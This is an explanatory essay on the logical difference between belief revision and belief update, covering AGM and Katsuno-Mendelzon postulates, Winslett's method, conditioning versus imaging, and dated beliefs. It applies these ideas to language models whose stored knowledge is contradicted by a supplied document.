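# Wrong or out of date? Belief revision and belief update when a document contradicts what a language model learned

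## What is the difference between correcting a belief and recording a change?

A large language model is a program that answers questions and writes text after training on a very large collection of documents. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training text well. The weights come to encode many facts, so a model can name the capital of Peru when given only the question. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone.

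A model's stored knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, and ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that model has a cutoff of January 2026 and was released on June 9, 2026, about five months later. Anthropic plans to keep it in service until at least June 2027, when the gap will be about seventeen months. The models in Anthropic's current line-up have cutoffs of June 2026. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that its models may lack information about later events. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) compares stored knowledge to a snapshot of the world.

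Newer facts reach a model through its input, as when a user pastes in an article, a search tool fetches a web page, or a retrieval system adds passages from a collection to the question. Any such text is a supplied document, and sometimes it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Static training data explains why some stored knowledge is outdated, since the text it came from was right when somebody wrote it. Incorrect knowledge often comes from text that was already wrong when it appeared, and fresher training data of the same quality would not fix it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) attributes the "outdated or incorrect knowledge" in language models to static training data, which accounts only for the outdated part.

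Logicians treat the two repairs as different operations. Revision means changing beliefs because new information shows that they were mistaken about the same situation. Update means changing beliefs because the situation they described has since changed. (In everyday English people "update" a belief for either reason. The logicians' word is narrower.)

### A chief executive and a birth year

Suppose a model with a training cutoff of January 2026 learned that A is the chief executive of a company. In October 2026, a user gives it a news article in which the chief executive is B. Suppose the model also learned that a historian was born in 1948, and the user gives it an obituary with 1951 as the birth year.

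Birth years do not change, so either the model or the obituary is wrong. Who runs a company is a mutable fact, one that can stop being true, so B may simply have replaced A between January and October. But A may never have held the post, or may have left in 2024, and the training text may have contained too many old pages for the model to pick up the departure. In either of these last two cases, the model was already wrong at its cutoff, and its belief about the chief executive calls for revision just as the birth year does. A mutable fact may have changed since the cutoff, but its mutability alone does not show that it did.

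The difference shows in the answer to an earlier-date question, one about how things stood before the change that the document reports, such as who ran the company in March 2025. If B replaced A in the summer of 2026, the right answer is still A, and a model that now answers "B" has lost a true belief about the past while updating an outdated one about the present. If A never held the post, "A" is wrong for March 2025 too, and the model no longer has grounds for anything it inferred from that belief, such as that A approved the company's accounts that spring. The obituary, if correct, also changes the answers about earlier dates. The historian turned forty in 1991, not 1988, and in 1968 was a schoolchild of seventeen, not a student of twenty.

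The truth of a dated belief, such as "A was chief executive in March 2025", does not change later. The undated "A is chief executive" combines a dated belief about the period the training text covered with persistence, the expectation that things stay as they are unless something changes them. If the world has changed since then, the model must give up only the extension of the dated belief to the present, but if it was wrong about that period, it must give up the dated belief too. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern find it somewhat misleading to contrast static with changing worlds, because what matters for revision is that the sentences are static, meaning that their truth does not change over time.

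The same new sentence can also have different consequences for other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she then learns that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If she instead learns that somebody has since put a book on the table, she should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may be next to it. She ends up believing that there is a book on the table in both cases, but what she can infer about the magazine depends on whether the news describes the original situation or a later change.

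Finding an error also gives a reason to doubt other beliefs from the same source, because mistakes tend to share a source. In another example from the encyclopedia, a reader has learned from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend explains that the book is a historical novel, and the reader drops both beliefs. Later a reliable source confirms that Cleopatra had a child. The reader should accept this, but it would be odd to go back to believing that she had a son and a daughter. (The example challenges a formal principle that removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything that was removed with it.) Similarly, if the historian's birth year came from a careless biography, the school and first job given in that biography are suspect too. A change of chief executive gives no reason to doubt the articles that named A, which were right when they appeared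 and remain good evidence about 2025. It is hard for a language model to act on this difference, however, because its weights contain no list of which text taught it which fact.

The supplied document has been right in the examples so far, but it may also be false. A reporter may have misread a press release, a hoax may have got into the search results, or the obituary writer may have confused two historians of the same name. The model should then keep its original answers, A and 1948, for both the past and the present. Standard revision and update don't allow this, because both require the reader to accept the new information. Later theories relax that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes semi-revision, in which a reader accepts a contradicting sentence only if it has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it contradicts.

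Aravanis and Koutras (2026) propose something similar for reports of change in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*. They point out that a reported change may be unreliable, or impossible given how things stood before, and they let the reader accept only part of it. In their example, a robot is told to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can still move it but can't fill it, so the sensible belief afterwards is that the cup is on the table and empty. A cautious reader of the news article could likewise accept that A has left and withhold judgment on B. To decide whether the old belief was wrong, the world has changed or the report is false, the reader has to compare the probabilities of all three.

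### In what sense a model believes

"Belief" here means only something that helps predict a model's answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 differently worded questions to nine models about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's answers on a case, they estimated a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They did much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models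 believe anything. They also distinguish the model, which is the weights, from an instance, which is the weights together with the text of a particular conversation. A supplied document can alter every later answer from that instance, but it doesn't change the weights, so the next user who asks without supplying the document will hear about A again.

### Where the distinction came from

The distinction began with databases. Creignou, Haret and colleagues, in *Belief Update in the Horn Fragment*, trace update to 1983 work by Fagin and colleagues on deductive databases, which derive further facts from stored ones. Keller and Wilkins (1985), in *On the Use of an Extended Relational Model to Handle Changing Incomplete Information*, considered databases with gaps in them and distinguished "modeling incompletely known worlds" from "modeling changes in these worlds". A clerk does the first when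 filling in an employee's missing address that a colleague has found, and the second when recording that the employee has moved, though the keystrokes may be identical.

Three years later, Wilkins, now publishing as Marianne Winslett, showed what goes wrong when a system ignores this. In *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett (1988) criticised a method that took in new information by keeping as many of the old sentences as were consistent with it. In her example, Aunt Agatha asks a robot to put her television on either of two ventilation ducts, and the system records "the television is on duct 1 or on duct 2". She then asks for it to go on duct 1. The old sentence is consistent with that, so the system keeps it. Finally, she asks the robot to take the television off duct 1. Because the system still has the old sentence, it deduces that the television is on duct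 2, when it could just as well be on the floor.

The sentence about the two ducts was true when the system recorded it, but the system went on treating it as a description of the present. Winslett attributed the method's error to a confusion between the state of the world and the description of that state. Her own method started from each possible world, one complete way the room might be, and changed that world as little as the action required. With a preference for leaving objects where they are, it gave the right result, that the television is on duct 2 or on the floor.

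Philosophers had meanwhile developed a theory of belief change separately. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what is now called the AGM theory, after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. It gives rules for giving up a sentence, for adding one, and for revision, which adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it. It became the dominant theory in the field, but it doesn't represent time explicitly. It takes a set of beliefs and a new sentence and returns a new set, without marking whether the new sentence is about the same moment as the old ones or a later one.

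In a 1991 paper, reprinted as *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that no single set of rules, including AGM's, would suit every application. They used revision for "new information about a static world" and update for a world that had changed. They thought most database updates were of the second kind, such as "increase Joe's salary by 5%". That instruction makes little sense as a correction, because the new figure depends on the old one having been right. They concluded that the AGM rules needed drastic modification before they could describe update, and supplied a separate set.

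Research on language models came to the same distinction through model editing, a technique that alters a small part of a model's weights to change a single fact. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, separated "knowledge correction" from "knowledge updating" and criticized editing methods for failing to distinguish them. They tested this on 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as successive heads of government, each starting from a fact that GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, could already recall. Editing with a method named ROME replaced the old fact as though it had never been true. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 99.99 percent of dated questions about the new fact, but only 2.41 percent of those about the old one.

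Correction has been hard to test. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) observed that almost all evaluations changed a true answer to a false one, so developers learn little from them about fixing errors, and that real errors were getting harder to find as models learned more. It proposed, among other things, editing facts from 2024 into models with training data from 2023 or before. This test is convenient, but where the new fact replaces an old one, it tests update, so success would not show that a method can correct a mistake.

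Editing methods have since become better at preserving answers about the past. In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that after a change the old answer "merely ceases to be current". So they want an edited model to give the old answer to questions about dates before the change, and the new answer to questions about later dates or with no date. Their method optimises a single edit for all three kinds of question together. On LLaMA-3, it beat the best earlier method by 33.7 percentage points on undated questions and by 23.3 points on a measure of consistency across dates.

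## How do the formal rules of revision and update differ?

In the example of the book and the magazine, there are four possible worlds: book only, magazine only, both, and neither. Someone who knows that exactly one of the two is on the table considers only the first two worlds possible, and both theories treat those two worlds as her belief state. She believes whatever is true in both of them, so she believes that the table isn't empty but has no belief about whether the book is on it.

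If she learns that the book was there all along, she rules out the magazine-only world, because the news is false there. Revision leaves her with the book-only world.

Suppose instead that somebody has sent in a robot to put the book on the table if it isn't already there. She can't strike out the magazine-only world, since the table may have looked like that when the robot came in, so she has to work out what the robot's action does in each world. It changes nothing if only the book was on the table, and it leaves both there if only the magazine was. Update thus leaves her with two worlds, book only and both. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj credit the example to Winslett in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*; in their version, the book and the magazine are on the floor.

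### Plausible worlds and nearby worlds

If the news is false in every world she thought possible, striking out worlds leaves her with none. She then has to turn to worlds she had ruled out, and the two theories have different rules for choosing among them.

For revision, she ranks all the worlds by how plausible they are given her belief state as a whole. The worlds she thinks possible have rank 0, and the rest rank higher. When she learns a new sentence, she picks the lowest-ranked worlds in which it is true. In the example, the worlds with only the book or only the magazine on the table have rank 0, and the worlds with both or neither might have rank 1. If she learns that the book is on the table, she picks the world with only the book, because it ranks lower than the world with both.

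In update, each world has its own ranking of all the worlds by how near they are to it, with itself the nearest. The agent takes each world she thinks possible, finds the nearest world or worlds in which the new sentence is true, and collects the results. She never compares her starting worlds with one another. Lang concludes from this, in *Belief Update Revisited*, that the new sentence has to be the effect of an action and cannot be an observation.

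Boutilier (1994), in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, gives a case in which new information contradicts the old beliefs. A database records that Fred earns $40,000 at a certain grade and works in either Purchasing or Finance. It then receives a new salary for him, $50,000. A raise of that size is more likely to come without a promotion in Purchasing and with one in Finance. The nearest world in which Fred earns $50,000 therefore has him at the same grade if he is in Purchasing but a grade higher if he is in Finance, and the updated database keeps both outcomes as possibilities.

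Now suppose that Fred earned $50,000 all along and a clerk mistyped the figure. If nobody at his grade in Finance earns that much, Fred can be in Finance only if the database also has his grade wrong. If two errors are ranked as less plausible than one, the revised belief is that he is in Purchasing, so the corrected salary is evidence about his department. Update can't use the salary this way because it has to keep at least one outcome for each starting point. Both departments therefore stay possible, unless large raises tend to come with a transfer.

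### The two sets of postulates

The rules, which logicians call postulates, constrain the result of an operation but not how it is reached, and they do not mention rankings. In the notation below, φ stands for the old beliefs and μ for the new sentence, while ψ and ν stand for other beliefs and sentences. The result of revising φ by μ is written φ ∘ μ, and that of updating φ by μ is written φ ⋄ μ. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The statement φ ⊨ μ means that μ is true in every world in which φ is true, and φ ≡ ψ means that the two are true in the same worlds. A sentence is consistent if it is true in at least one world, and complete if it is true in exactly one.

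Katsuno and Mendelzon condensed the eight AGM postulates into six for a language with finitely many basic statements. *A Brief History of Updates of Answer-Set Programs* (Leite and Slota, 2021) gives the six postulates listed below, but the labels and plain wording are this report's own.

| Revision | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | φ ∘ μ ⊨ μ | She believes the new sentence afterwards. |
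| R2 | If φ ∧ μ is consistent, then φ ∘ μ ≡ φ ∧ μ | If the new sentence is consistent with her beliefs, she simply adds it and gives up nothing. |
| R3 | If μ is consistent, then φ ∘ μ is consistent | She ends up with consistent beliefs unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
| R4 | If φ ≡ ψ and μ ≡ ν, then φ ∘ μ ≡ ψ ∘ ν | Wording makes no difference. |
| R5 | (φ ∘ μ) ∧ ν ⊨ φ ∘ (μ ∧ ν) | Anything she would believe on learning μ and ν together, she would also believe on learning μ and then simply adding ν. |
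| R6 | If (φ ∘ μ) ∧ ν is consistent, then φ ∘ (μ ∧ ν) ⊨ (φ ∘ μ) ∧ ν | The reverse also holds, provided that ν is consistent with what she believes after learning μ. |

Five of the eight update postulates correspond to the first five for revision, but U2 and U3 ask for less.

| Update | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | φ ⋄ μ ⊨ μ | She believes the new sentence afterwards. |
| U2 | If φ ⊨ μ, then φ ⋄ μ ≡ φ | If she already believed the new sentence, nothing changes. |
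| U3 | If φ and μ are both consistent, then φ ⋄ μ is consistent | Consistent beliefs stay consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
| U4 | If φ ≡ ψ and μ ≡ ν, then φ ⋄ μ ≡ ψ ⋄ ν | Wording makes no difference. |
| U5 | (φ ⋄ μ) ∧ ν ⊨ φ ⋄ (μ ∧ ν) | The same as R5, for update. |
| U6 | If φ ⋄ μ ⊨ ν and φ ⋄ ν ⊨ μ, then φ ⋄ μ ≡ φ ⋄ ν | If making μ true also makes ν true, and the other way round, both have the same outcome. |
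| U7 | If φ is complete, then (φ ⋄ μ) ∧ (φ ⋄ ν) ⊨ φ ⋄ (μ ∨ ν) | From a single starting world, any world that could result from making μ true and also from making ν true could result from making "μ or ν" true. |
| U8 | (φ ∨ ψ) ⋄ μ ≡ (φ ⋄ μ) ∨ (ψ ⋄ μ) | If she is unsure which of two situations holds, she works out each one separately and keeps both results. |

R5 and U5 rest on the assumption that a person who learns a sentence learns nothing more from the fact that it reached her. Friedman and Halpern point out that both theories make this assumption. In their example, a trekker in Nepal who finds out that it is raining in Boston may also conclude that Nepal has cable television. A news article likewise comes with a date and a publisher, and neither theory accounts for what a reader can infer from them.

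Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that the postulates and the rankings are equivalent. Their 1989 representation theorem for revision is that an operation satisfies R1 to R6 exactly when every belief state has a plausibility ranking of the kind described above and the operation always picks the lowest-ranked worlds in which the new sentence is true. The ranking must compare every pair of worlds, though it may contain ties, and logically equivalent beliefs must share one ranking. Their 1991 theorem for update is that an operation satisfies U1 to U8 exactly when every world has its own nearness ranking, in which that world is strictly first, and the operation collects the nearest worlds. These rankings need not compare every pair of worlds.

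The theorem for update requires a language with finitely many basic statements. In *Analytic AGM Revision*, Areces and Becher (2012) constructed an operation for infinite languages that satisfies the update postulates but doesn't fit any set of nearness rankings.

The theorems don't determine what the rankings contain. Two people can obey R1 to R6, learn the same sentence and still disagree, because one finds a clerk's error more plausible than the other does. When a document contradicts a belief, R2 doesn't apply, and the result depends mostly on a ranking that has to come from outside the rules, such as from knowledge of how often clerks make mistakes or how often companies replace their chief executives.

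### Why no operation can obey both sets

In the book-and-magazine case, R2 alone determines the result of revision. The news is consistent with "exactly one of them is on the table", so she adds it, and the two sentences together imply that there is no magazine. For update, U8 divides her beliefs into the two starting worlds. U2 leaves the book-only world unchanged, because the new sentence is already true there. The postulates do not determine what the magazine-only world becomes. If the table had room for only one object and the robot had to clear it first, that world would become book-only, and she could conclude that there is no magazine. On an ordinary table, the nearest world is the one in which the robot has added the book and left the magazine alone, so both are on it.

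Adding R2 to the update postulates produces a contradiction. If she starts from "exactly one" and the robot puts the book on the table, R2 gives "book, no magazine". By U8, that result includes every world that can follow from the magazine-only world, so none of those worlds can have the magazine on the table. If she starts from "the magazine is on the table", which is true in the magazine-only world and the world with both, R2 gives "book and magazine". By U8, this result also includes every world that can follow from the magazine-only world, so all of those worlds must have the magazine on the table. No world can meet both conditions, but U3 requires the magazine-only world to lead to at least one possible world.

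The two sets of rules also differ when the old beliefs contradict each other. If two clerks have entered "the table is empty" and "the book is on the table" in the same database, there is no world in which both entries are true. Revision can repair this. The plausibility ranking covers every world, even when the old beliefs rule them all out, so there is always a lowest-ranked world in which the new sentence is true. R3 therefore requires a consistent result whatever the old beliefs were.

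If the existing beliefs contradict each other, update has no possible world to start from and cannot make them consistent. U2 gives the same result, because contradictory beliefs already entail every sentence, including the new one. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, counts this as an important difference from revision. The difference follows from the operations' assumptions. As Leite and Slota explain, update assumes that earlier information was correct when it arrived, whereas revision assumes only that the new information is better than the old. Revising by even a trivial sentence, such as "the book is on the table or it isn't", can therefore restore consistency, whereas updating by it never changes anything.

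### Winslett's operation and its critics

Computing an update requires a specific measure of nearness. The best-known comes from Winslett's possible models approach. Each candidate world has a list of the basic statements on which it differs from the starting world. A candidate is ruled out if its list contains everything on another candidate's list and more. All the remaining candidates count as nearest. In the example, when the starting world has only the magazine on the table, the world with both objects differs from it on one statement, whether the book is on the table. The world with only the book differs on that statement and on whether the magazine is on the table, so it is ruled out. The representation theorem guarantees that the possible models approach satisfies all eight update postulates.

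The method checks whether one list of changes contains another, not which is shorter, so it can keep very different outcomes. In another scene from Aunt Agatha's living room, her television stands on duct 1 and her bird cage on duct 2, with a newspaper and a magazine on the floor. Both ducts are blocked, which makes the room stuffy. She asks the robot to put the television on the floor. If no other object moves, duct 1 is no longer blocked and the room is no longer stuffy. If the newspaper flies onto duct 1, the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy, but the newspaper has moved. Neither list of changes contains the other, so the method keeps both outcomes, along with four more in which the magazine or the bird cage moves. Winslett's preference for leaving objects where they are then removes every outcome except the one Aunt Agatha would expect, in which only the television moves.

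A method that changes the old world as little as possible can also preserve a belief after the reason for it is gone. Leite and Slota describe someone who plans to go to a restaurant because they have money, and who would otherwise go home. Then a thief takes the money. A 1996 method for updating logic programs, built on Winslett's idea, makes only the changes needed to fit the news, so the person has no money but still plans to eat out.

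News that contains an "or" causes a different problem. Suppose the table is empty and Agatha tells the robot to put the book or the magazine on it. Under the possible models approach, exactly one of them ends up there, because putting down both would change more than necessary. The approach therefore turns an inclusive "or" into an exclusive one. If the book is already there when she gives the order, nothing changes under this approach, as U2 requires. Doherty and colleagues object that the robot is free to carry out the order in several ways, and that knowing where the book was beforehand shouldn't make its choice predictable. Their own version first removes all beliefs about the basic statements that affect whether the new sentence is true, then adds that sentence.

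This version breaks U2, U5, U6 and U7, and they defend the breaches with cases like this one. The book is on the table and the magazine isn't. The robot receives the order "remove the book, or put the magazine on the table, or do both". If we then add that at least one of the two is on the table, the magazine must be there, but the book may or may not be. Together, the two sentences are equivalent to "the magazine is on the table", but an order to put the magazine on the table would have left the book where it was. U5 requires the first result to imply the second, and it doesn't.

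In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi (1999) checked ten update operations from the literature against the eight postulates and found that the majority violate most of them. They argued that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. They also argued that an update should not treat "or" as exclusive, which gives a further reason to reject two of the postulates. They found only two of the ten operations satisfactory. According to Lang, they regard U1, U3 and U8 as uncontroversial, and U4 to a lesser extent.

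The difference between revision and update in the book-and-magazine case still holds despite this criticism, since it depends mainly on U8. The version by Doherty and colleagues, which rejects half the postulates, gives the same answer as Winslett's. It removes all beliefs about the book, including the one connecting it to the magazine, and then adds that the book is on the table, so nothing follows about the magazine.

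### Conditioning and imaging

Both operations have counterparts for degrees of belief. Conditioning, the ordinary way of learning from evidence in probability theory, corresponds to revision. One sets the probability of every world in which the new sentence is false to zero and scales up the others in proportion until they add up to 1. The counterpart of update is imaging, which David Lewis introduced in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976). Here every world in which the sentence is false passes its whole probability to the nearest world in which it is true. (Lewis assumed that there is always exactly one such world.)

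Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 to there being only a book on the table and 0.3 to there being only a magazine. Conditioning on "the book is on the table" removes the 0.3 and scales the 0.7 up to 1, so she becomes certain that there is no magazine. Imaging leaves the 0.7 in place and moves the 0.3 from only a magazine to both, so the probability that there is a magazine on the table stays at 0.3.

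The contrast is nearly as sharp if she isn't quite certain that exactly one of them is there:

| World | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Magazine only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total for the magazine* | *0.32* | *0.03* | *0.32* |

Imaging has its own form of U8. If someone is unsure which of two probability assignments to adopt and takes their average, imaging the average gives the same result as imaging each one and then averaging. Conditioning lacks this property, because conditioning on a sentence that is more probable on one assignment also shifts weight toward that assignment. This shift is how evidence about one thing can also be evidence about another, as Fred's corrected salary was about his department.

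Conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. Imaging did so in the simpler version of the example, where it gave 0.3 to a world that had a probability of zero. If she had been certain that the book was *not* on the table, she couldn't have conditioned on its being there, because there would have been no probability to scale up. Ordinary conditioning therefore covers the same case as R2, in which the news is compatible with what she believed. To handle contradictions by conditioning, a reader has to give every belief some chance of being wrong beforehand.

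Popper functions avoid the difficulty by treating conditional probabilities as basic, so they are defined even when the condition has probability zero. In *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions*, Cross (2022) notes that imaging and ordinary conditioning agree only in the most trivial models, but proves that imaging on a sentence can always be described as conditioning a Popper function on some sentence that implies the first.

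### Starting from one fixed set of beliefs

Despite these differences, *Revision vs. Update* (Peppas, Nayak and colleagues, 1996) concluded that for a single fixed belief set K, "revising K is much the same as updating K". It showed that the construction for update can essentially reproduce the results of revision. One way is to copy the plausibility ranking for K once for each world in K, moving that world to the front of its copy. The copies are valid nearness rankings because each world in K comes first in its own. For any new sentence, collecting the nearest worlds that satisfy it gives the same result as revising K. In the book-and-magazine case, the nearest such world to the magazine-only world is then the book-only world, as though putting down the book made the magazine disappear.

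Bonanno reached the same conclusion in a different way, using an example similar to the book and the magazine. Someone outside two closed rooms, A and B, believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. In one scenario, a camera shows her that the light in B is on, and by revision she concludes that the light in A is on too. In the other, she watches a robot enter B, where a motion sensor switches on the light if it was off, and she can't conclude anything about A. Bonanno models both scenarios with the same worlds and initial beliefs. The models differ only in which world with B's light on counts as closest to the world with both lights off. In the camera scenario, it is the world with both lights on, and in the robot scenario, it is the world with only B's light on.

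Bonanno also compared the postulates one by one. For a fixed and consistent belief set, most of the AGM postulates either appear among those for update or follow from them, but two are stronger than their update counterparts. One requires the reader to keep all her old beliefs whenever the news is consistent with them, whereas U2 requires this only if she already believed the news. The other applies a condition like R6 to every belief set, whereas even a strengthened theory of update applies it only to complete ones. So update can reproduce any revision of K, but revision can't change "exactly one" to "book, magazine unknown", because R2 forbids it.

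In Bonanno's model, a revised or updated belief is one the person already held in conditional form, such as "if the light is on in B, it is on in A". Bonanno concludes that this casts doubt on the usual view that both theories describe how people respond to new information, because supposing that something is true is different from learning it.

The imitation also works for only one belief set at a time. Suppose someone is certain that only the magazine is on the table. If she updates using the nearness rankings that reproduced revision for "exactly one", learning that the book is there would force her to conclude that the magazine isn't, although nothing in her beliefs connects the two. A revision could keep her belief that the magazine is there. Areces and Becher stress that the AGM postulates don't constrain how revisions of different belief sets relate to one another, whereas U8 does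 constrain how updates of different belief sets relate.

Suppose Ann believes that a book is on the table and has no opinion about a magazine, Ben believes that the magazine is there and has no opinion about the book, and Cara believes that both are there. They all learn that at most one of the two was ever there. By revision, Ann concludes that there is a book and no magazine, and Ben concludes that there is a magazine and no book. Cara held both of their beliefs, but their conclusions contradict each other, so she has to give up a belief that one of them keeps. If they learn instead that a robot has removed an item if necessary to leave at most one, Winslett's update method gives all three the same belief, that exactly one is on the table. Ann can no longer be sure the book is there, even though the news was consistent with everything she believed, because if both items were there, the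 robot may have taken the book.

A language model whose stored knowledge names A as chief executive, with no uncertainty about anything connected with the post, resembles someone who considers only one world possible. In that case, the plausibility ranking used in revision and the nearness ranking used in update can be identical, and after an article that names B, both operations produce the belief that B is chief executive. Only a question about an earlier date would distinguish an error about A from a change of chief executive, and such a question cannot be expressed in a language whose sentences are all undated.

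## Is a document that reports a change an input for update at all?

Putting dates into the sentences removes that limit. "A is chief executive" becomes a series of sentences, one for January 2026, one for February and so on. But dates also cast doubt on the idea that a changed world calls for update. Friedman and Halpern point out that revision requires only that the truth of the sentences doesn't vary. Dated sentences meet that requirement, so revision can deal with change too. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008), in *Compositional Belief Update*, add that revision also suits someone investigating what really happened in a past event.

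A reader whose beliefs have dates attached and who accepts the October article about B has to give up either her belief that A was chief executive in January or her expectation that A stayed. Either change is a revision, and she can make it without knowing beforehand whether she was mistaken or the company has changed its chief executive.

### Update rewritten with dates

Friedman and Halpern put belief revision and belief update into a common setting. A history gives the complete state of the world at every moment. The agent begins with a plausibility ranking of histories. Each time she observes something, she rules out the histories that don't fit, and she believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones that remain. In revision, nothing that the sentences describe ever changes, and the ranking compares every pair of histories. In update, every sequence of states is possible, and the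 ranking compares two histories at the first moment they diverge. The one with the smaller change at that moment is more plausible, whatever happens later.

They then take a system that performs update and replace each sentence p with "p is true at time 1", "p is true at time 2" and so on. The histories and their ranking stay the same. The rewritten system comes close to meeting their requirements for AGM revision, but its ranking need not compare every pair of histories. A smaller shortfall is that AGM revision assumes the agent could learn any consistent sentence at any moment, whereas in the rewritten system she can't observe at time 1 what will be true at time 2. Friedman and Halpern consider neither problem serious, because other logicians had already worked out forms of revision with incomplete rankings and the missing observations are easy to add. They conclude that a large part of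 the difference between revision and update comes from the choice of language.

Update's ranking never compares the plausibility of two histories that begin in different states. In the example of the book and the magazine, one history begins with only the book on the table, and nothing happens. Another begins with only the magazine, and somebody adds the book. A ranking that compared all histories could make the uneventful one more plausible, and someone who then saw the book would infer that there had been no magazine. Under update's ranking, she has to keep both histories as possibilities, as U8 requires. Dated sentences let her express beliefs about the past, but she also needs a ranking that compares different pasts before she can use the news to favour one of them.

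### The borrowed car

Friedman and Halpern use a story to show what goes wrong when update is applied to a series of observations. At time 1, a woman parks her car in front of her house with a full tank. At time 2, she is indoors. At time 3, she comes out and finds the car where she left it. At time 4, she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband may have driven the car while she was inside, if he also has keys, or the car may have leaked, if it has leaked before.

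Under update, she instead concludes that the fuel disappeared between times 3 and 4 for no known reason. A history in which her husband takes the car contains something abnormal at time 2, while one in which the fuel simply vanishes can stay normal until time 4. Update selects the history whose first abnormal event comes later.

The postulates lead to a similar difficulty. Her beliefs at time 3 are the same as at time 1, by U2, because nothing she observed at times 2 and 3 contradicted them. Update depends only on her current beliefs and the new sentence, so she has to react to the fuel gauge exactly as she would have just after parking, regardless of the time she spent indoors.

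Friedman and Halpern concede that the result is partly an artefact of their representation. Katsuno and Mendelzon described one change at a time and did not cover sequences of changes, and some other ranking of histories might satisfy the same postulates without placing every surprise at the last moment. Update also gets the present right in this story, since the car is there and the tank isn't full. But it is wrong about when and why the fuel went.

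Update assumes that each new sentence describes a later moment than the one before, but a language model may receive documents out of order. For example, a user may paste in an October article that names B as the holder of a post, and then a March article that names A. If the model treats the March article as a second update, it will conclude that A has returned to the post. Dating both sentences removes the conflict, and the order in which the articles arrive no longer matters.

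### Orders and observations

Lang's objection, that the new sentence has to be the effect of an action ("make this true"), rests on U8, a postulate with the same meaning as the definition of progression, the method planners use to predict the result of an action. Lang compares update to sending out a robot that never reports back, with the instruction to make a sentence true, whatever state it finds, by following certain rules. Lang sums this up as "what you foresee is what you get". Waiting until the robot has finished brings no new information, so the agent can't learn anything about how things were before.

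The agent can learn something about the past from an observation. The observation rules out some states of the world today. Because things tend to persist, it also counts against some states of the world yesterday, and then against whatever would have followed from those. U8 rules out this inference about yesterday, because every starting world has to contribute its own outcomes to the result. Lang finds only one case in which the new sentence could be an observation, namely when the state of the world at one moment has no connection with its state at the next. The old beliefs would then be useless, and the agent would believe only the new sentence.

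In Lang's simpler example, an observer believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and that whoever is there tends to stay. The observer then sees Bob walk out. He must have been inside, so Alice wasn't, and the office is now empty.

Update can't reach this conclusion. It starts from two possible worlds, one with only Alice in the office and one with only Bob. In the first, "Bob is not in the office" is already true, so nothing changes and Alice is still there. In the second, Bob leaves and the office is empty. Under U8, both outcomes remain possible, so the observer knows only that Bob is out. Update could give the right answer only if Bob's absence somehow caused Alice to be there. Update's result would be reasonable if the observer had sent someone to get Bob out of the office in case he was there, and had heard nothing more.

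The example depends on her seeing Bob *leave*. Lang remarks in a footnote that the outcome would be the same if she now saw him outside his office. That is right if she knows he has just left. If she learns only that he isn't in the office now, this is consistent with everything she believed, and revising her dated beliefs gives the opposite answer, that Bob was never there and Alice was and still is. Undated sentences can't express the difference, because both observations are written as "Bob is not in the office".

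Lang's other example is closer to a change of chief executive. On Monday, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob heads the mathematics laboratory. On Tuesday, an observer learns that one of them has resigned, but not which one. On Wednesday, the observer learns that Charles now heads the mathematics laboratory. Since heads of laboratories usually keep their posts for a long time, the observer should conclude that Bob resigned and that Alice still heads the computer science laboratory.

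Revision with dated beliefs gives this result. On Monday, she expects both heads to be there on Tuesday and Wednesday. Tuesday's news contradicts that expectation, and the smallest correction is that one has left and the other is staying. Wednesday's news that Bob is no longer head is consistent with this, so by R2 she adds it to her beliefs. It follows that Bob left on Tuesday and Alice didn't. The alternative, in which Alice resigned on Tuesday and Bob left a day later, requires two departures instead of one.

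Update handles Tuesday correctly, but only by chance, according to Lang. The observer's beliefs on Monday were complete, so she had nothing left to learn about Monday. After Tuesday she considers two worlds possible, one in which only Alice is still in post and one in which only Bob is. On Wednesday, update makes Charles head of mathematics in both. In the first world, Alice remains head of computer science. In the second, Charles replaces Bob, so neither original head is left. Under U8 both outcomes remain possible, so the observer doesn't know whether Alice still has her job. She would be right to be unsure if Wednesday's message had been the university's order to remove Bob and appoint Charles, regardless of what had happened on Tuesday.

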